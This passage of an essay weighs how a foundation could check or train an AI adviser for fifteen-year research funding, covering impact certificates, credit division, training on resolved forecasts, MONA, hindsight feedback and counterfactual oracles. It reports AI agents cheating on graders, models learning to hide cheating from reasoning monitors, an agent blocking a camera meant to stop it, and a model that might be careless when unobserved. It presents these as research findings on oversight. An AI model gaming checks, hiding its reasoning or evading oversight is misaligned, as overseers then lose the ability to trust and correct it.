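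Any of these would work only as well as forecasts made in 2026 about 2041, whose accuracy nobody can yet check. If the foundation trusted those forecasts enough to base its payments on them, it could use them to make grants in 2026, and the chemists wouldn't have to look for investors.

### Dividing the credit

Even a judge who knew everything that had happened would have to decide who caused it. Suppose one laboratory discovers a drug and another finds a way to manufacture it. Neither contribution is useful alone, but together they are worth $10 million. There would be no usable drug without the first laboratory, so it can claim the full $10 million. The second can claim the same, and a funder who accepted both claims would pay $20 million. If both laboratories had instead discovered the same drug independently, neither could claim anything, because the other would have discovered it anyway.

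Game theorists often use the Shapley value to divide such sums. It averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they might have joined. In both cases above, each laboratory gets $5 million. The shares always add up to the right total, but the method also pays for repeating a discovery that needed to be made only once. It also requires a value for every combination of contributors, and the judge will have observed only one of the 1,023 combinations that ten contributors can form.

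The organisers of the Impact Purchase did not evaluate teaching at a summer programme because they couldn't separate it from other people's work there. They also turned down an application from someone who had persuaded others to translate papers, because they couldn't separate the persuading from the translating. For joint projects, they wanted the participants to agree on their shares before applying.

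That works when participants are willing to agree. Buterin foresaw rival groups issuing tokens for the same project, each with its own version of who did what. The judges would then have to choose between them, a kind of judgment he wrote "cannot be avoided entirely".

Christiano raised a related concern in 2014. Physicists studying high-energy particles may produce results in cosmology as a by-product. If cosmology funders bought the certificates for those results, they would be paying for something they would have had for free. The same concern could apply to the antibiotics programme in 2041 if a drug company testifies that it was about to start a similar search.

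### Will the funder still pay?

An investor can be right about the work, the judge and the division of credit, and still receive nothing. In *Optimism Retro Funding*, Cervone (2024) told a conference that Optimism planned to award another 800 million OP in future rounds. A developer who heard this might reasonably have started a project hoping for a share.

The awards were already shrinking. In July 2025 voters approved up to 1.35 million OP for the next round, according to the Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025). In January 2026 Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the programme would stop for at least twelve months. The foundation said it might propose other uses for some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still in reserve. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) explained that community-led allocation "no longer aligns" with its strategy, which now centred on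 business customers. The funder had changed its priorities less than five years after the original proposal, although no judge had found that developers' work since the last round was worthless.

An investor in 2026 has to consider fifteen years of such changes. If her trust in the funder halves, so does the amount she will pay for a certificate, however good the programme. If enough investors reason this way, the chemists can't raise the money, and the foundation will have nothing to buy in 2041.

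The foundation could remove the doubt by signing a binding contract and handing the prize money to a trustee. The contract would have to define success precisely enough for a court to enforce, so the foundation would again face the difficulty of writing a fifteen-year resolution rule. With payment guaranteed, investors who want 10% a year would put up the $10 million for a prize of $139 million. At 5% interest, the foundation would have to give the trustee $67 million today, and would get it back only if the search failed.

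## What happens when an AI adviser is trained or checked against a substitute?

So far the foundation has used its indicators, panels and AI judges to check an existing adviser. An AI company could also use these substitutes to train one. Training would adjust the model thousands of times towards whatever scores best, so a substitute that is good enough for checking may be far too weak for this use.

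### Checking and training

Suppose a panel detects 99 out of 100 ways of making a bad programme look good. An adviser that writes one report without knowing the panel's weaknesses has a 1% chance of winning approval for a bad programme. A developer who trains the adviser against the panel gives it many attempts. After 50 different approaches, the chance that at least one has worked is about 40% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and after 500 it is over 99%. Training then makes the successful approach more common, until the adviser uses it for every bad programme. The panel's false-alarm rate was 1% when the foundation measured it and could now be close to 100%. The earlier corrections for a judge's errors don't help, because they assume the error rates stay the same.

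Goodhart's law applies here to a model instead of laboratory staff, and current models do exploit the way they are graded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Developers can evidently reduce cheating a great deal, at least where testers know what it looks like, but it would be harder to recognise in advice about 2041.

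When developers train on a model's written reasoning, the model may learn to hide its cheating. Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), estimates this effect from a small training run that was not part of any product. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The foundation can learn something by reading its adviser's reasoning, but less if the developer trains the adviser to please whoever reads it.

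### Training on resolved questions

One way to avoid relying on a judge that can be fooled is to train the model on the outcomes of real events. A language model's training data ends at a certain date, so developers can test its forecasts on more recent news, such as last month's. They can turn that news into questions, show the model only what was published beforehand, and score its forecasts immediately.

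Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, did this with 5,120 questions and Qwen3-32B, an open model. The model made four attempts at each question, and training reinforced the reasoning behind those that scored above the group's average. This also rewards lucky, overconfident guesses, but luck should largely cancel out over thousands of questions. Before training, the model's Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions was 0.247, little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by always answering 50%. Training improved it to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211.

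A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee that training rewards honesty. A common training method divides each group's scores by their standard deviation to put all questions on the same scale. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that this can change the probability that the model is trained to report.

Suppose the evidence supports a forecast of 70%, and the model's attempts are scattered closely around that figure. Their Brier scores are spread in proportion to 0.3 (1 − 0.7) if the event happens and to 0.7 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes each yes count 7/3 times as much as each no. In a large group, the odds that training aims for therefore change from 7:3 to

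(7 ÷ 3) × (7 ÷ 3) = 49:9

which is a probability of 84%. Once the model says 84%, the same arithmetic pushes it to about 93%, and it stops only at 100%. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, models trained this way did become overconfident, although they picked the right answer about as often as before. A foundation that counted only correct answers would have noticed nothing. The remedy is simple, which is to leave out the division.

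Using 1,028 events from Polymarket, Ye and colleagues also trained their model to search for its own evidence and to forecast each event on several dates before it resolved. Their Brier score adds up the errors on every possible answer, so it runs from 0 (best) to 2. On later events, the model's score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 with training, while giving every answer the same probability scored 0.771. The trained model still did clearly worse than the market's prices.

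To find out what the model had learned, the researchers gave different models the same articles. The trained model beat the original by about 0.06. The articles it had chosen improved the score of whichever model read them by only another 0.011 to 0.016. Even without any articles, the trained model beat the original by 0.035. It had therefore mostly learned how to turn information, or the lack of it, into a probability.

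The largest of these training sets comes from *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which used language models to generate about 52,000 questions from news articles. The questions ask for a name or a place, such as who will be the next prime minister of Ukraine, so the model has to think of the possibilities itself. When the researchers rewarded only correct answers, the model's stated confidence became worse than useless. When they used only a version of the Brier score, the model gave the safe but uninformative answer "Unknown", with almost no confidence, about 40% of the time. Adding the two rewards together cut that to about 4%.

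These methods still rely on judgment. In Turtel and colleagues' work, a language model decides what happened, and the researchers discard questions that it can't resolve with high confidence. Chandak and colleagues use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the correct one. This judging is easy because the models have access to news from after the event. But the forecaster is trained mostly on questions with clear answers, so it gets little practice on questions without them, such as how much a research programme is worth.

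### From weeks to years

Long time horizons are the harder problem. Turtel and colleagues' questions resolved within days or weeks. Ye and colleagues found that training on several dates instead of one helped early forecasts most. It improved the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before settlement, and by 0.017 for those made in the last three days. That is encouraging, but fifteen years is about 400 times as long as two weeks.

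Chandak and colleagues used Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues' consistency checks on questions up to 2028 to test longer-range forecasts. Their paper reports that training reduced inconsistency by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same model, gives smaller overall reductions of 15% and 4%. It also reports that the model became 46% and 37% worse at giving an event and its opposite probabilities that add up to 100%. Both sets of results show how well the forecasts fit together, but not how accurate they are, because the events haven't happened yet.

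In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) favour much larger training runs but list reasons why outcomes are hard to train on. Outcomes are noisy, similar events are rare, and a model can collect rewards without reasoning properly. All three problems get worse as forecasts look further ahead. Few fifteen-year questions have resolved, many of their answers share a cause, and today's models already know the answers.

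### Supervising the reasoning

If outcomes are unavailable, a developer can reward good reasoning instead. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), written for Ought, the research organisation that built the AI research assistant Elicit. They wanted AI systems to work in steps that people can understand and check. They argued that outcome-based training produces systems that are good at whatever is easy to measure, and that it helps little with long-range forecasts or policy advice. They also expected this training to become more dangerous as systems got better at gaming the measure.

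The foundation might ask its adviser to list past antibiotics programmes, estimate how many succeeded, and explain how this one differs. A microbiologist could check each step today. But plausible steps can still lead to a false conclusion. The reviewer's approval is also a substitute, and if the reviewer rewards persuasive steps, training on that approval can make the adviser more persuasive without making it more accurate.

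Farquhar and co-authors (2025), a group mostly at Google DeepMind, tested a related idea in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval). In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action gets credit for later rewards, so the system can learn a plan whose first step serves only to make the last step easy to score. Under MONA, an overseer rates each action by how good it looks for the long run, and that rating is the action's only reward.

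In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose its code passes thorough tests half the time and trivial ones 95% of the time. Ordinary training credits the first step with the later reward, so the model learns to write trivial tests. With MONA, the first step earns only the overseer's rating of the tests, perhaps 0.8 for thorough ones and 0.2 for trivial ones, so the model has no reason to make its second step easier. Farquhar and co-authors found that ordinary training taught the model to write undemanding tests and that MONA prevented this.

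Another experiment used a simple grid in which an agent earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was meant to stop it after the first box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera and keep going, whereas the MONA agent delivered one box. In a third experiment, about loan applications, ordinary training taught a model to write notes for a later step that secretly included information it was supposed to leave out. MONA didn't require the overseer to recognise any of these tricks, because the system never learned that they earned more reward.

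A system trained with MONA can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't appreciate in advance. The MONA agent in the grid collected less reward than the agent it was compared with, which was desirable there because the extra reward came from cheating. But suppose an unfashionable kind of chemistry is the best hope for new antibiotics, and the overseer doesn't see why. An adviser trained on results would eventually learn to recommend it, but one trained with MONA never would. MONA also doesn't prevent deception within a single step, such as a misleading paragraph that impresses the overseer straight away.

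### Judging advice in hindsight

That last weakness matters most for an adviser whose only job is to write a report. Liang and co-authors (2025), in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), start from the fact that people who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess.

A shopper might ask a chatbot whether a television has a feature that it lacks. They might rate a false yes 9 out of 10 at the time but 2 once the television arrives, and rate an honest no 6 both times. The chatbot would learn to lie if trained on the immediate ratings and to be honest if trained on the later ones.

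Liang and co-authors avoided waiting for real outcomes by simulating what happened next and having the evaluator rate the advice after seeing the simulated result. They tried this for shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice, using language models in place of customers during training. Training on immediate feedback produced assistants that earned good ratings but left users worse off. With simulated hindsight, the ratings matched users' real interests much more closely. In a later study, human participants got more of what they wanted from the assistant trained with simulated hindsight and were more satisfied with it.

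The researchers also give a theoretical argument that hindsight helps even when the AI's own model of the world produces the simulation, because the evaluator no longer relies on what the advice led them to expect. The simulation still has to be roughly right, though. A simulator can look up whether a television has a feature, but for the antibiotics programme it would have to forecast in 2026 how likely the search is to succeed by 2041. If it shows success in 60% of its simulated futures when the real chance is 30%, the evaluator will teach the adviser to be twice as optimistic as it should be.

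MONA and RLHS address different dangers, though they seem to conflict because MONA's protection depends on rating an action before anyone sees its result, while RLHS relies on hindsight. An adviser that only writes reports has more opportunity to mislead its readers than to change the world, so hindsight is the better safeguard. If it also ran the laboratory, it could make the results look good, so rewarding it for them would be riskier.

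### The antibiotics programme, stage by stage

The foundation could combine several substitutes without training on any of them. Suppose its adviser recommends the antibiotics programme in 2026 and attaches two indicators for year 2, a panel verdict for year 5 and an AI verdict for year 10. The panel approves 90% of good programmes and 20% of bad ones, and the AI judge is expected to approve 95% and 10%. The adviser's honest forecasts might be:

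| Year | Question | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Has the team found a compound that kills resistant bacteria in the laboratory? | 62% |
| 2028 | Has a drug company agreed to develop one? | 26% |
| 2031 | Does the panel judge that the programme will succeed? | 41% |
| 2036 | Does the AI judge agree? | 36% |
| 2041 | Has the programme succeeded? | 30% |

All five come from the same beliefs, and they differ because the questions do.

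The adviser should also state in advance what each result would mean. Suppose it expects 90% of successful programmes and 50% of unsuccessful ones to find a compound by 2028, and 40% and 20% to attract a company. If the two indicators are independent once the final outcome is given, the forecast for 2041 should change as follows:

| Compound | Company | Chance of this result | Success by 2041 |
|---|---|---|---|
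| Yes | Yes | 18% | 61% |
| Yes | No | 44% | 37% |
| No | Yes | 8% | 15% |
| No | No | 30% | 6% |

Finding no compound is bad news whether or not the programme attracts a company. Failing to attract a company matters much less, because most successful programmes wouldn't have attracted one by then either. If the programme finds a compound but attracts no company, it looks slightly more likely to succeed than it did at the start. An adviser that had committed to these numbers couldn't dismiss a missing compound in 2028 as a minor setback.

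A failed indicator is weaker evidence about the adviser, which had given it a 38% chance of failing. Suppose the foundation trusted this adviser and a more pessimistic one equally, and the second had given a 70% chance of failure. If no compound appears, the odds favour the second by 70 to 38, so the foundation's trust in it should rise from 50% to about 65%. The foundation shouldn't choose which adviser to keep on the basis of one result.

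The panel's verdict needs more care because its members will have read the 2028 results. If both indicators failed but the panel approved the programme, treating its verdict as independent evidence would raise the chance of success from 6% to 22%. That update would be wrong if the panel's error rates depend on the results it has seen. A panel that only repeated what the indicators had shown would add no information, so the foundation should ask it to state what new evidence it used. The AI judge in 2036 may share the adviser's mistakes, and will also have read the panel's verdict unless the foundation withholds it.

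### Who chooses the indicators?

The adviser shouldn't choose its own indicators, for the same reason that a model shouldn't set the tests for its own program. An adviser whose reward depends on indicators coming true will pick easy ones. Scoring its probabilities properly doesn't solve this. A forecaster who honestly gives an event a probability of c expects a Brier score of c × (1 − c), so predictable questions give better scores:

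for a compound in animal tests, at 40%: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

for at least 20 published papers, at 90%: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

An adviser that wanted a low score would choose the papers, although the compound is far more informative.

The foundation could let the adviser propose twenty indicators and have someone else select the two that would change the forecast most. It should also compare the adviser's score with those of other forecasters on the same questions, which removes the reward for choosing easy ones. A person still has to judge which early results matter, but the adviser being tested no longer makes that judgment.

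### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the adviser's forecasts have only been compared with events. Once the foundation publishes them, they can also affect events, a problem Lee and colleagues list among the challenges for AI forecasting.

Suppose the programme has a 30% chance of success if its scientists stay. If the adviser publishes a forecast of 2%, other funders withdraw, the best scientists leave, and the chance falls to 2%. An honest forecast of 30% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while the self-fulfilling forecast has one of about 0.02. A system trained to minimise that score would learn to publish the forecast that ruins the programme, and its accuracy record would look excellent.

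A published forecast can influence a judge more gently. Suppose a panel estimates a probability, then moves it a fifth of the way towards the adviser's. If the two were originally ten percentage points apart, the gap shrinks to eight, and the squared-error penalty falls from 0.01 to 0.0064. The adviser looks more accurate because the panel has copied some of the adviser's error.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a remedy called the counterfactual oracle, which he and Xavier O'Rorke describe in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. On a few randomly chosen occasions, a machine hides the answer from everyone and later compares it with what happened. The system receives a reward only for those hidden answers. People read all its other answers.

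The adviser in the example would then do best to say 30%, because only a hidden forecast can be scored, and a hidden forecast can't frighten anyone away. As when only a few random grants are reviewed, the adviser has to treat every question as though it might be scored.

With 400 small grants, the foundation could hide 20 forecasts and go without the adviser's help on those grants. With one large programme, it can't do this often enough to learn anything. Hiding forecasts also doesn't shorten the wait, because the hidden cases still need real outcomes, although the foundation could use the method to keep forecasts away from a panel. The adviser's forecast also estimates what would happen if nobody read it. If a forecast of 30% is correct on that basis but causes funders to leave once they read it, readers will be too optimistic unless they allow for that effect.

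### Does the skill carry over?

A developer can train an adviser on thousands of short-range questions, but the foundation wants its opinion on a long-range one. Lukas Finnveden, in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), thinks something useful can carry over if people understand what the system has learned. Finnveden expects training data to become scarcer as the questions look further ahead. Questions about tomorrow's newspaper will provide enough data to teach a model habits that nobody can put into words. Questions one to twelve months ahead should provide enough to find out which kinds of reasoning work. Beyond a year, there will be no ground truth to train on, and developers will have to rely on human feedback.

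Finnveden would use the middle range as a "lab" for learning what feedback to give. Researchers could test, for example, whether arguments from analogy tend to produce good forecasts, then reward or discourage them in answers about the distant future. Such a lesson might apply in 2041, but nobody could tell whether a very long prompt that happened to improve scores would still work. A second team in the same lab would try to make the AI subtly misleading. If people accepted its bad advice about next year, they should assume that a deceptive system could also fool them about the next decade.

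Some evidence supports optimism. Chandak and colleagues trained a model only to forecast, but it also became better calibrated on general knowledge and science questions. Ye and colleagues' model improved mostly at turning evidence into probabilities, a skill likely to be useful at any horizon.

Ought's argument supports the opposite conclusion. Training on outcomes rewards whatever works on questions that have outcomes, which may be a sense of how newspapers report events or how often announced deadlines slip. Neither helps much in judging whether a new class of antibiotics is possible. The adviser can also tell which questions don't have outcomes yet, because a question about 2041 includes the date. A system that has learned to be careful when someone will check its answers might be careless, or worse, when it can tell that nobody will, and good results on checkable questions can't rule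 this out.

Developers could test part of the disagreement now by training a model only on questions that resolve within a month and trying it on questions that take a year. If the improvement from training shrinks steadily as questions take longer to resolve, there is little reason to expect much of it to remain at fifteen years. If the improvement doesn't shrink, the case for trusting the adviser is stronger, though a year is still a small part of fifteen. Finnveden suggests testing longer periods with models trained only on old text, perhaps leaving out the last 30 years. Such a model could make forecasts about antibiotics from the evidence available in 1996, and researchers could compare them with what happened by 2011. As with any backtest, they would first have to keep later information out.
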